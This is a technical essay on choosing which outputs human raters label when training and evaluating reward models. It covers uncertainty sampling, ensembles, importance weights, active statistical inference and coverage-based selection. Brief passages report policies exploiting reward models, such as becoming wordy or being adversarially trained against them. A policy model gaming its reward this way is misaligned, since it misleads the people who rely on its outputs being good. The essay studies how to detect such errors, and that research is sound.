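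Recalibrating a model doesn't necessarily send such pairs to raters. *WildReward* (2026) reports good calibration on pairs after Platt scaling, which fits a single logistic curve that converts reward gaps into probabilities. The curve can correct confidence on average, but it assigns the same probability to every pair with the same gap. A pair with a wide gap in the wrong direction still gets a confident prediction, so it stays near the bottom of the queue.

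Part of the problem may be how reward models learn from labels. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that standard training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same hard label. With many votes per pair, the model could learn the difference from the vote shares, but with only one, a large model can fit every vote as if it were certain. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on graded judgements with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between prediction and judgement. Their paper is theoretical, and they did not test this on reward models.

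### A negative result from 2022

Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier attempt to choose human feedback actively for fine-tuned language models. Their main reward model had 417 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They used each selection rule to choose 4,096 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

The researchers compared random choice with least confidence, ensemble variance and a form of Thompson sampling that picked the comparison to which one randomly drawn ensemble member gave the highest reward. None of the three did significantly better than random choice. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and when they tested the models on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

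Better selection may have had little room to improve accuracy. Even after training on the full dataset of more than 90,000 comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with raters on only about 62% of test comparisons, 12 points better than guessing. Any gain from choosing 4,096 labels well was probably limited to those 12 points, and a small gain would be hard to detect with five runs per rule.

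Gleave and Irving considered three explanations. The ensemble might be bad at estimating epistemic uncertainty, the rules might make poor use of good estimates, or all the comparisons might be about equally informative. Poor calibration was an unlikely cause, because the predictions were well calibrated on average.

To test the first explanation, they trained a separate model, the oracle, on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, drawing the labels at random according to the oracle's probabilities, so they knew exactly how noisy each label was. For each comparison, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's and how much the ensemble members disagreed. If disagreement were a good guide to error, the two measures would rise together.

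Disagreement within the ensemble correlated only weakly with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and at best 0.36, for an ensemble of 42, which means that disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Larger models did slightly better, but giving each member a different random sample of the data made no significant difference. Because the oracle was itself a model, errors it shared with the ensemble weren't counted, so disagreement could be an even worse guide to mistakes about people's preferences.

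Ensemble size probably accounts for only part of the weakness. Hahami and colleagues note that, if rewards are normally distributed, a variance estimated from K ensemble members has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)). That is 100% with three members, about 71% with five and 22% with 42. Yet Gleave and Irving's correlation between disagreement and error rose by only 0.11 between three and 42 members, and disagreement was still a poor guide to error with 42.

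Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike. They had made each one by copying the same pretrained language model, giving it a new final layer and fine-tuning the whole network. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but it also gives every member the same initial representation of language. If that representation leads one member to misjudge a summary, the others will probably misjudge it too. They suggested pretraining several separate models, or using ensembles with thousands of members.

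### Tests of the shared-pretraining explanation

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether separate pretraining makes reward models differ more. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

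On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. They differed much more when one model picked the best of several new responses and the others scored its choice. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the response tended to overrate it too, while those from other runs gave it significantly lower scores. This gap did not disappear in the larger models. On summaries and on helpfulness, two models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time.

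These results support Gleave and Irving's explanation but also show its limits. Ensembles with separate pretraining gave more reliable rewards than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, but all members shared some errors. In one example, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user's question. Policies trained for summary quality became too wordy, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. A variance rule would probably not send such outputs to raters, because the members agree about them. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test rules for choosing which outputs to label, so it is still unknown whether separate pretraining would make active selection beat random choice.

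Disagreement seems more useful for unusual outputs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a third model that stood in for human judgement. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses from a fine-tuned language model. It was −0.70 on responses written by a model trained to find weaknesses in the reward models, so the responses the two models disagreed on most were usually bad. Gleave and Irving measured how disagreement relates to error rather than quality, but both results suggest that an ensemble is a poor guide to which ordinary outputs need a label.

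Larger models have not solved the problem either. *RewardUQ* compared four methods on models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters: two kinds of ensemble, one method that randomly switches off parts of a single network, and one that estimates uncertainty in the weights of a network's final layer. No method was consistently best. Increasing model size helped less and less, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. Methods that used a frozen model's embeddings did considerably better when that model had already been trained to predict preferences. The study did not use any of the estimates to choose which outputs to label.

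Gleave and Irving's result is therefore weak evidence about what active selection can achieve with current models, and some later ensemble-based selection rules beat random choice. Their explanation, that models sharing a pretraining run also share errors, has held up better. Neither scale nor separate pretraining has removed all of these shared errors.

### Comparisons on which raters split

A high uncertainty score can be just as misleading. Suppose that, of the 1,500 uncertain pairs in the earlier example, 1,200 split raters evenly and the other 300 are pairs on which the model lacks data. If uncertainty sampling drew its 500 labels evenly from the 1,500 pairs, 400 would go to split pairs and 100 to pairs the model could learn from. Random choice would reach only 15 of the 300, plus 10 of the confident errors. Uncertainty sampling can therefore waste four-fifths of its labels and still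 find more useful pairs than random choice.

But uncertainty sampling takes the pairs closest to 0.5 instead of drawing evenly from the uncertain range. Once a model has learned that raters split on a certain kind of pair, its predictions for those pairs will be very close to 0.5, while its predictions for unfamiliar pairs may be anywhere in the range. In the worst case, all 500 labels go to split pairs. The problem can also grow from one round to the next, because unfamiliar pairs leave the uncertain range as the model learns about them, while split pairs stay there however many labels they receive.

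Labels on pairs that divide raters evenly add little. If one rater picks A and another picks B at p = 0.5, the two gradients cancel. Telling an even split from a 60–40 one with 95% confidence takes about 100 votes on the same pair. A developer who collects one vote per pair gets an essentially random label. Uncertainty sampling can then produce overconfidence, because a model that fits the label closely becomes confident about a pair on which raters are divided.

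Split pairs probably also take longer to judge, since raters have to reread two similar or equally good responses to find a reason for choosing one. If such a pair took seven and a half minutes instead of five, 500 labels would take about 63 hours instead of 42. Uncertainty sampling would then have a further disadvantage that doesn't show up when methods are compared only by number of labels.

Gleave and Irving suspected that this was why least confidence did no better than random choice in their experiment. Label noise varied greatly between pairs of summaries, and they thought it was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. But the variance rule, which is meant to avoid split pairs, did no better in the same experiment, so label noise can't be the whole explanation.

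### Questions a model can't learn to answer

Uncertainty rules select some items even though people would agree on the label. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found many such items in visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They tested eight selection methods, including least confidence, entropy, BALD and rules that favour variety, with five models on four datasets. In almost every case the methods did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse. Starting with more labelled data didn't change this.

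To find out why, the researchers trained a model on a whole dataset and recorded the probability it gave the correct answer to each question in each pass through the data. For 25% to 30% of questions, this probability started low and stayed low. Labelling errors were too rare to account for so many. The researchers read 100 of these questions from each of the two largest datasets, and all of them fell into a few groups. Some required reading text in the picture, such as a word painted on a car, which the model couldn't do. Others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol, or several steps of reasoning. A few were vague, such as a question about what was on a shelf that held several things.

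Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers, because the questions in each group resemble one another but differ from the rest of the data. The active methods selected them first and moved on to easier questions only when few were left. Random sampling selected them in proportion to their share of the pool, so at least 70% of its labels went to questions the model could learn from.

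BALD did not avoid these questions either. It estimated epistemic uncertainty by running one network many times with different parts switched off, and on these questions the answers varied from run to run. In theory, such variation means more labels would help, but here they didn't, because the model lacked an ability that no reasonable number of labels would give it. Something similar could happen with preferences. If the better of two legal answers is the one that cites a real case, a rater can look the case up, but a small reward model can't, and it can't learn from labels about other cases whether this one exists.

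When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the hardest-to-learn half of the pool, active methods needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, at least for questions about pictures. Developers can't use the same method to avoid outliers, because it requires the correct answer to every question in the pool to identify which ones to remove.

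## How uncertainty sampling can settle on a wrong answer, and how random draws correct it

Under uncertainty sampling, a confident error can be permanent, even though each new batch of labels changes the model. The first few labels set a boundary between the items the model predicts raters will favour and those it predicts they will reject. Each later batch comes from items near the current boundary and moves it a little. If the model is wrong about a group of items far from the boundary, raters never see those items, so nothing corrects the mistake.

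### A threshold in the wrong place

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, use points on a line to show the problem. Each point is labeled + or −. The learner must choose a threshold, and it predicts − to the left and + to the right. The points form four groups that hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The third group lies in the middle of the line, and its left half is − while its right half is +. No threshold classifies every point correctly. The table compares w, a threshold in the middle of the third group, with w*, a threshold between the first and second groups.

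| Group, from left to right | Share of data | True label | Prediction with w | Prediction with w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | − | − | − |
| Second | 5% | + | − (wrong) | + |
| Third, left half | 2.5% | − | − | + (wrong) |
| Third, right half | 2.5% | + | + | + |
| Fourth | 45% | + | + | + |
| Error rate | | | 5% | 2.5% |

The learner starts with a few random labels, most of them from the two large groups. If it starts with ten, the chance that none comes from the second group is 0.95^10, or about 60%. In that case, its labels are − on the far left and + on the far right, so it sets its first threshold near the middle, inside the third group. It then queries the point closest to the threshold, which is also in the third group. A − label moves the threshold right and a + label moves it left, until it converges to w. Every later query also falls in the third group, so the learner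 ends with an error rate of 5% however many labels it gets, although w* would give 2.5%.

Random sampling doesn't have this problem. Among 1,000 random labels, about 50 come from the second group and about 25 from the left half of the third. The threshold w gets the 50 wrong and w* gets the 25 wrong, so a learner that minimises its errors picks w*. Unlike uncertainty sampling, random sampling is statistically consistent here, meaning that it converges to the best available classifier as labels accumulate.

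Querying near the boundary is still sensible if some threshold classifies every point correctly, because it then amounts to a binary search, in which each label halves the range where the threshold could be. Dasgupta calculates in *Two faces of active learning* that a binary search would need about 20 labels where random sampling needs a million. But preference data never meet this condition, because raters disagree and no reward model fits all their verdicts.

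Dasgupta traces the failure to the learner's reliance on a single threshold. Every threshold between the two large groups fits the first labels equally well, but these thresholds classify the second group differently. A learner that kept all of them, and requested a label for any point they classified differently, would not overlook that group. It could do this without listing the thresholds by retraining twice for each new point, once with a + label added and once with a −, and requesting the label only if both versions fit the data well. Two training runs per candidate would take far too much compute for a large reward model. An ensemble approximates this method with less compute, but it works only if its members make different predictions for the overlooked group, and members that share a pretraining run may not.

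The same failure occurs with real text. In *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) report that Schütze and colleagues observed a "missed cluster effect" in text classification in 2006, in which active learning can leave whole clusters of documents unqueried. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in high dimensions because there are more places where a group can go unnoticed. Language model embeddings have thousands of dimensions. Dasgupta and Hsu propose grouping the pool into clusters and sampling from each.

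### Why more labels don't help

Mussmann and Liang use the zero-one loss, the share of items that a classifier gets wrong, to explain why uncertainty sampling gets stuck. For a reward model, this is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that the rater rejected. Developers can't train on the zero-one loss directly, because a tiny change in a model's weights usually changes none of its predictions on the training data, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They minimise a smooth substitute instead, such as the negative log-probability of the rater's choice.

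Suppose the developer adds one labelled item and retrains the classifier on everything collected so far. Mussmann and Liang show that the weights θ change as follows:

θ_new = θ_old − P⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the substitute loss on the new item, and P is a matrix that measures the curvature of the total loss. Multiplying a gradient by such a matrix, which is called preconditioning, changes the length and direction of the step. If the developer draws the new item at random, the average of ∇ℓ is the gradient of the substitute loss over the whole population.

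Under uncertainty sampling, the new item always lies near the boundary, and the average becomes

E[∇ℓ] = η ∇Z_r(θ).

Here η is positive, and Z_r is a smoothed version of the zero-one loss. The parameter r sets how far from the boundary an item can lie and still be selected. As r shrinks, Z_r approaches the true error rate. Training still minimises the substitute loss on the labels it has, but because of how the items are chosen, each step moves, on average, down the slope of the population's error rate.

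Moving a boundary slightly changes the verdict only on the items it crosses, and uncertainty sampling selects those items. Each label pushes the boundary toward putting its item on the correct side. If most of the labels just to the left of a threshold are +, they push the threshold to the left, and the error rate falls.

Unlike the substitute loss, the error rate can have several local minima, points where any small move raises it. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, w is one. As the threshold moves left from w, it first crosses the − half of the third group, which raises the error rate from 5% to 7.5%. It must then cross the whole second group before the rate falls to 2.5%. The learner gets labels only from close to w, and all of them support keeping the threshold there.

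Mussmann and Liang's proof requires several conditions:

- The substitute loss must be convex in the weights, so that it has no local minima of its own, and it must be smooth.
- The model's scores must be smooth, and the data must lie within a bounded region.
- The chance of selecting an item must vary continuously with its score, treat both sides of the boundary alike and be zero beyond some distance.
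- The loss must be exactly linear close to the boundary.

The logistic loss used for preferences fails the last condition, but Mussmann and Liang show that the resulting error vanishes quickly as r shrinks. Their proof that each step goes downhill on average also requires strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The initial random sample has to grow roughly as the two-thirds power of the label budget to keep this penalty from outweighing the data. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the initial sample would be about 460, ignoring constants. Their convergence proof guarantees only that the learner reaches a point where the smoothed error rate is flat, which could be a poor local minimum.

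The theorem assumes convexity, so it doesn't apply to a reward model whose developers train the whole network, and for large networks it is at best an analogy. It can apply when developers train only a final layer on frozen embeddings, as Zhao and Jun did.

### Better than labelling everything

The same theory explains why uncertainty sampling sometimes beats training on all the data. Training on all the data minimises the substitute loss, but the weights that do this may not give the lowest error rate. In one of Mussmann and Liang's experiments, the data came from four clusters, and a straight boundary could classify any three of them correctly. The error rate had four local minima, at about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Minimising the logistic loss on the whole population gave an error rate of about 20%. Uncertainty sampling started with one labelled item per class and could end at any of the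 four minima, depending on those two items.

Lewis and Gale found a similar benefit in their original work on uncertainty sampling. They measured classifiers by F-score, which combines the share of relevant texts that a classifier finds with the share of the texts it flags that are relevant. According to Mussmann and Liang, classifiers trained on 999 selected texts had a higher average F-score on six of ten categories than those trained on all 319,463.

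Uncertainty sampling did not usually produce such gains on real data. Mussmann and Liang ran it on 22 public datasets with random starting sets of 2 to 7,000 labels, 2,860 runs in total. They let each run continue until it had no new items to select, to see where it settled. On most datasets, uncertainty sampling ended with a higher average error rate than random sampling for most sizes of starting set. Larger starting sets lowered both the average error and the variation between runs. Mussmann and Liang therefore advise against the common practice of starting with one example per class.

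Even in the favourable cases, a reward model could rank more pairs correctly and still give badly inflated rewards to some kinds of response. The zero-one loss doesn't measure this error because it depends only on the order of the rewards. The error matters in reinforcement learning because the policy also learns from the size of the rewards.

### Mixing in uniform draws

The simplest protection is to choose some of the items at random. Let the pool contain N items, let s_i be the uncertainty score of item i, and let S be the sum of all the scores. The developer chooses a number e between 0 and 1 and gives item i this probability of selection at each draw:

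p_i = (1 − e) s_i / S + e / N.

A share e of the draws is uniform over all items, and the remaining 1 − e favours uncertain ones. Any item can therefore reach raters, and the scores affect only how likely each one is to be drawn.

The labelled set still contains too many uncertain items. To correct this, the developer gives each label an importance weight, 1/(N p_i). Let ℓ_i be the model's loss on item i. The expected value of the weighted loss from one draw is

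Σ p_i × ℓ_i / (N p_i) = Σ ℓ_i / N,

which is the average loss over the pool. The probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the uncertainty scores are nonsense. And since p_i is at least e/N, the product N p_i is at least e, so no weight can exceed 1/e.

In the pool of 10,000 pairs from the discussion of confident errors, the model is uncertain about 1,500 pairs and confident about 8,500, and it is wrong about 200 of the confident ones. Suppose each uncertain pair has a score of 1, every other pair has a score of 0, and e is 0.2. Of 500 draws, 400 are made according to the scores and 100 are made uniformly.

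| | Uncertain pairs | Confident pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the pool | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Selection probability per draw | 0.00055 | 0.00002 |
| Expected number of draws | 415 | 85 |
| Importance weight | 0.18 | 5 |
| Expected draws × weight | 75 | 425 |

The bottom row has the same proportions as the pool, 15% and 85%. On average, the draws include two of the 200 confident errors. Each has a weight of 5, so together they count as ten, the number expected in 500 random draws.

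With only two confident errors expected, there is about a 13% chance that the draws find none. The large weights also make estimates noisy. If a quantity varies about equally among uncertain and confident pairs, the 500 weighted labels estimate its average about as precisely as 117 random labels would. A larger e reduces the noise but leaves fewer labels for uncertain pairs.

A developer who takes only the highest-scoring items can't correct the bias afterwards, because the other items had zero probability of selection and no weight can make up for missing labels. In the example, an estimate based only on uncertain pairs would omit all 200 confident errors, which are 2% of the pool. The developer also has to record each item's selection probability when drawing it, because the scores change whenever the model does. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that when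 a method sets its own selection probabilities, the selection bias is known exactly and the right weights can be computed.

### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a complete learning method on such weights. Items arrive one at a time. For each item, the method computes a probability p from the item and the labels collected so far, then sends the item to a rater with probability p. If the rater labels the item, that label gets the weight 1/p. The method then picks the model with the lowest weighted loss.

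Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this method is consistent if p never falls below some fixed minimum, p_min. Given enough items, the weighted loss of every candidate model comes close to its true loss, so the model with the lowest weighted loss is close to the best available. A uniform share provides such a minimum. The guarantee is weak when p_min is small, because the method may need up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, or 200 times as many if p_min is 0.1.

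They get a stronger result by choosing p more carefully. Their rule keeps every model that has done nearly as well as the best one so far, and sets p to the largest possible difference between any two of these models' losses on the item. If the models all make the same prediction, p is zero, and skipping the item is safe because its label couldn't change their ranking. In the threshold example, the remaining thresholds classify the second group differently, so its points would have a high chance of selection. With this rule, the final model is nearly as good as one trained on labels for every item in the stream.

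In practice, Beygelzimer and colleagues approximated the set of remaining models with ten decision trees and used a minimum probability of 0.1. On five standard datasets, the method used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Compared with a supervised learner trained on all the labels, its error rate was within one percentage point on four datasets and about three points lower on the fifth. Beygelzimer and colleagues did not report how well the supervised learner would have done with a random 40% of the labels, so these results don't show how much of the saving came from active selection.

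They also prove a limit on how many labels any active learner can save. Let η be the error rate of the best available model and d a measure of how flexible the models are. On some problems, any active learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² labels to come within ε of the best error rate, while supervised learning needs on the order of dη/ε². Ignoring constants, the saving on those problems is at most a factor of 1/η. Because raters disagree, even a perfect reward model would get roughly 15% to 28% of preference labels wrong, so the largest possible saving on such problems is about four- to sevenfold, far smaller than a reduction from a million labels to twenty.

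In a stream, the learner sees each item once and can only accept or decline it. *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019) points out that a developer who has the whole pool from the start can tune the sampling probabilities across every item, as the formula for p_i does. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) analyses the streaming version with newer theoretical tools.

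### When weights help training and when they hurt

Developers seldom want to pay for the same label twice. In the example with 10,000 pairs, about 50 of the 500 draws would repeat an earlier one, so a developer would normally remove each pair from the pool once a rater has judged it. The simple weights are then no longer exactly right, as Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show. For draw number m out of M, they replace 1/(N p_i) with

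1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1),

where q is the item's probability of being the next draw from what remains. This weight averages 1 at every position in the sequence. It is exactly 1 if the draws are uniform, and also if raters label the whole pool. For the first draw in the example, the weight is 4.8 instead of 5 for a confident pair and 0.22 instead of 0.18 for an uncertain one. The correction is therefore small when raters see only one pair in twenty.

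Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether the weights improve training. The weights clearly improved linear regression: with only a few labels, the weighted model came close to the one that labelling the whole pool would have produced. The researchers also trained small neural networks, with about 80,000 parameters, to classify pictures of handwritten digits and of clothes. Networks trained with the weights did about as well as networks trained without them or slightly worse, even though the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss and, on the digits, the weighted estimates were no noisier than the unweighted ones.

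This is because two biases were cancelling each other. A network that overfits has a lower loss on its training items than on new ones. Active selection favours hard items, which makes the training loss higher than it would be on typical items. Removing the selection bias leaves the overfitting bias uncorrected. Linear regression hardly overfits, so the selection bias is the only large one and removing it helps. Farquhar and colleagues describe active selection in neural networks as an accidental form of regularisation.

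The threshold example suggests another reason why rigid models need weights more than flexible ones. Suppose the learner has settled on w and collects 1,000 labels with e at 0.1. About 900 labels come from close to w, and roughly 450 of these are −. The 100 uniform draws include about five points from the second group. Without weights, w gets those five wrong while w* gets more than 450 wrong, so the learner stays at w despite having labels that count against it. With weights, each group counts in proportion to its share of the pool, and the learner chooses w*. A flexible model can learn that the second group is + without losing accuracy in the third, so it needs the five labels but not the weights.

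Uniform draws therefore probably matter more than importance weights for a large reward model trained end to end. If developers train only a final layer, the model is closer to linear regression and the weights are more likely to help. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test language models, and results from a network with 80,000 parameters may not hold for one with billions.

They also found that researchers mostly ignore the bias. Of 15 widely cited papers on active learning for image classification, only two mentioned it, and neither corrected for it.

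### Measuring what the model misses

Weights are much more clearly useful for evaluating a model that has finished training. Overfitting can't interfere as long as the developer keeps the evaluation ratings out of the training data. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that in this case the weights have little downside and usually help.

With uniform draws, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a model checks a large pool of outputs and flags 1% of them as bad. Raters then judge 500 outputs drawn at random from the whole pool. They find 15 bad outputs that the model had passed and 2 good ones that it had flagged. The corrected estimate of the share of bad outputs is

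1% + 15/500 − 2/500 = 1% + 3% − 0.4% = 3.6%.

The model had failed to flag most of the bad outputs. Checking only the flagged ones would have made the estimate of the bad-output rate even less accurate. About five of the 500 random outputs would carry a flag, and raters thought two of these were good, so the estimate would have fallen from 1% to about 0.6%.

The 3.6% estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.0% to 5.2%. Counting the bad outputs in the random sample without using the model would give about the same standard error. The model's predictions add little precision here because they are wrong about most of the bad outputs. If the model had made only two errors in the sample instead of 17, the interval would have been about a third as wide.

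Even if raters found no missed outputs among the 500, rare problems could also remain. The true rate of missed outputs could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or 6,000 bad outputs in a pool of a million.

Random sampling also helps when the model being trained generates the pool of outputs, because the model can't predict which ones raters will check.

### Active statistical inference

The 3.6% calculation is a special case of a method from Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*. Let f(X_i) be the model's prediction for item i, Y_i the rater's label and π_i the probability that the item goes to a rater. The estimate of the average label is the average, over the whole pool, of

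f(X_i) + (Y_i − f(X_i)) / π_i for items that raters labelled,

f(X_i) for all the others.

The predictions give a first estimate, and the weighted errors correct it. If every item has the same chance of selection, this is the calculation above, known as prediction-powered inference. Zrnic and Candès prove that the confidence intervals are still valid for large samples when the chances differ, however bad the predictions are.

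They also show that the variance is lowest when π_i, the probability of sending pair i to raters, is proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error. When both label and prediction are yes or no, the expected squared error is the chance that the prediction is wrong. A pair with a 50% chance of error should therefore be five times as likely to go to raters as a pair with a 2% chance, even though its chance of error is 25 times as high.

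This rule can spread labels far more widely than uncertainty sampling. Suppose a developer wants to know how often raters prefer the new policy's responses to the old one's across the pool of 10,000 pairs. If the chance of error averages 45% on the 1,500 uncertain pairs and is 2% on the 8,500 confident ones, the rule would give the confident pairs about 54% of the labels, while uncertainty sampling would give them none. The best labels for measuring a model can therefore differ greatly from those a training rule would select.

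The true chance of error is unknown, so Zrnic and Candès estimate it from the model's uncertainty. A confident mistake can then badly distort the estimate. Suppose raters will judge about 500 outputs from a pool of 10,000 to find out how many are bad. The model passes one bad output with such confidence that the output's selection probability is 0.001. If that output goes to a rater, its error counts 1,000 times, and the estimated share of bad outputs jumps by 10 percentage points. Most of the time raters won't see it, and the estimate will be slightly too low.

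Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in a share of uniform sampling, as in the formula for p_i. With a share of 0.5, every output in the example has a selection probability of at least 0.025, so no error can count more than 40 times or move the estimate by more than 0.4 points. They tune the share on past data if they have any. If they don't, and they train the model as labels come in, they default to 0.5. Half the budget is a large share for uniform draws, though these draws also supply useful labels.

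On data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, the method needed as little as a fifth of the labels that a classical estimate without a model would need. That saving reflects both the model's predictions and the active choice of items. Prediction-powered inference with uniform draws is a stricter baseline because it also uses the predictions, and active selection doesn't always beat it.

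In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model trained on so few examples that its uncertainty estimates were poor. Uncertainty sampling gave less precise results than uniform random sampling with the same budget, because some people had extreme selection probabilities. Its precision also varied much more between trials.

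They let the data determine the uniform share. They estimate how large the model's error is for each kind of item, then calculate which mixture of active and uniform selection would give the lowest variance. Because these error estimates could also be wrong, they choose the mixture with the lowest variance in the worst case, assuming the estimates are off by no more than a set amount. In the survey experiment, this gave more precise results than either active or uniform selection alone.

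Li and colleagues prove that with large samples the best mixture is at least as precise as either of the two sampling methods it combines. The proof assumes that their estimate of the best mixture converges to the true one, which requires good estimates of the model's errors. If confident errors are rare, a developer needs many random labels before the estimates reflect them, so a small project may do better with a fixed, generous share of uniform random draws. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) continues work on the method for averages taken over pairs or larger groups of items, and *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) also builds on it.

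## Representative and diversity-based sampling

Uniform draws can correct a mistaken model because they don't depend on its predictions. Several other selection rules also use only the contents of the pool, not the predictions. Representative rules are designed to match the pool's proportions, while diversity-based rules are designed to cover its range.

Researchers sometimes use the same name for representative and diversity-based sampling. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), a study of which traces to use for fine-tuning language models, includes a "topology baseline". On one dataset this baseline favours coverage by picking the traces farthest from those already chosen, but on two others it draws from clusters in proportion to their size.

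### What each aim selects from a small pool

Suppose a pool of 10,000 outputs is 90% chat, 9% code and 1% medical advice, and raters can judge only 100 of them as good or bad. If they judged every output, they would call 2% of the chat, 5% of the code and 10% of the medical advice bad, or 2.35% of the whole pool. The table compares four ways to choose the 100 outputs.

| Rule | Chat | Code | Medical | Standard error of the overall bad-output rate | Chance of seeing no bad medical answer |
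|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 90 on average | 9 on average | 1 on average | 1.5 points | 90% |
| Proportional allocation | 90 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 points | 90% |
| Allocation for precision | 85 | 13 | 2 | 1.5 points | 81% |
| Equal allocation | 33 | 33 | 34 | 2.2 points | 3% |

Uniform sampling gives the right proportions only on average. The 100 outputs have a 37% chance of including no medical answers and an 8% chance of including three or more.

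Equal allocation makes raters almost certain to see a bad medical answer, but it makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. Even after the developer weights each group by its share of the pool, the 100 labels give an estimate only about as precise as 47 random labels would.

Equal shares can be better for training a reward model. If each kind of output had its own reward weight, D-optimal design would maximise the product of the three label counts, which is largest when they are equal. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) gives a three-dimensional toy example with two common directions and one rare one. In it, D-optimal selection puts more weight on the rare direction than uniform sampling does, and achieves a significantly better worst-case reward.

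### Stratified choice

To stratify a sample, a developer divides the pool into groups, decides how many labels each group gets, and draws uniformly within each. Let group h hold a share W_h of the pool and get n_h labels, and let S_h be the standard deviation of its ratings. The estimate for the pool is the sum of each group's average rating times W_h, and its variance is

Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h.

Proportional allocation gives each group a share of the budget in proportion to its size. The number of labels each group gets then no longer depends on chance, but in the example this lowers the variance by less than 1%, because nearly all the variation in ratings is within the groups.

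Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the variance is lowest when n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.14 for chat, 0.22 for code and 0.30 for medical advice, so these groups get 85, 13 and 2 labels respectively, as shown in the table. This allocation gives a variance about 4% lower than uniform choice does. Zrnic and Candès's square-root rule applies the same principle to single items instead of groups.

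Even this allocation gives medical advice only two labels, because it makes up 1% of the pool and can barely affect the overall average. A developer who cares especially about medical errors has to change the rule to reflect that, for example by setting a minimum number of labels for medical advice.

### Clustering on embeddings

Stratified sampling requires a category for every output. If the outputs have no categories, a clustering algorithm can group them. The most common algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the outputs' embeddings, assigns each output to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

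The developer can then draw from each cluster in proportion to its size, which gives a stratified sample. Taking a single output from each cluster instead covers the range of outputs and gives a cluster of 20 the same weight as a cluster of 2,000.

A k-means centre is an average and usually isn't a real output, so the developer needs a further rule for choosing which output to send. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, build on a method called MaxHerding, which avoids this problem by choosing real items one at a time. Each choice is the item that most increases

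the average over the pool of exp(−d²/σ²),

where d is an item's distance from the nearest chosen item and σ sets how close an item must be to count as covered. In Bae and colleagues' tests on images, this worked significantly better than k-means.

### Core-set selection

MaxHerding improves average coverage. A core-set rule improves the worst case. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, choose items so that the largest distance from any item in the pool to its nearest labelled item is as small as possible. This distance is the covering radius, δ, and finding the set that minimises it is the k-centre problem. No known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, so they start with a greedy approximation:

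1. For every unlabelled item, find the distance to the nearest labelled item.
2. Select the item for which this distance is largest, and treat it as labelled.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible one.

Suppose seven outputs lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 30, and raters have already judged the one at 1. The greedy core-set rule uses its first label on 30, even if that output is gibberish, and then picks 11, which leaves a radius of 2. MaxHerding with σ = 2 would pick 10 or 11 first, because either one also covers the other, and then 30.

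Sener and Savarese justify minimising the radius with a bound. With probability at least 1 − γ, the average loss over the pool differs from the average loss over the labelled items by at most

δ(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n).

Here λ₁ limits how fast the loss can change with distance, and λ₂ does the same for the probability of each label. L is the largest possible loss, C is the number of different labels, and n is the size of the pool. With 10,000 items, L = 1 and γ = 0.05, the second term is only about 0.012, so the radius usually matters more.

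The number of labels doesn't appear in the bound, so an extra label tightens the bound only if it shrinks the radius. If the embeddings filled a ten-dimensional space evenly, halving the radius would take about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many labels.

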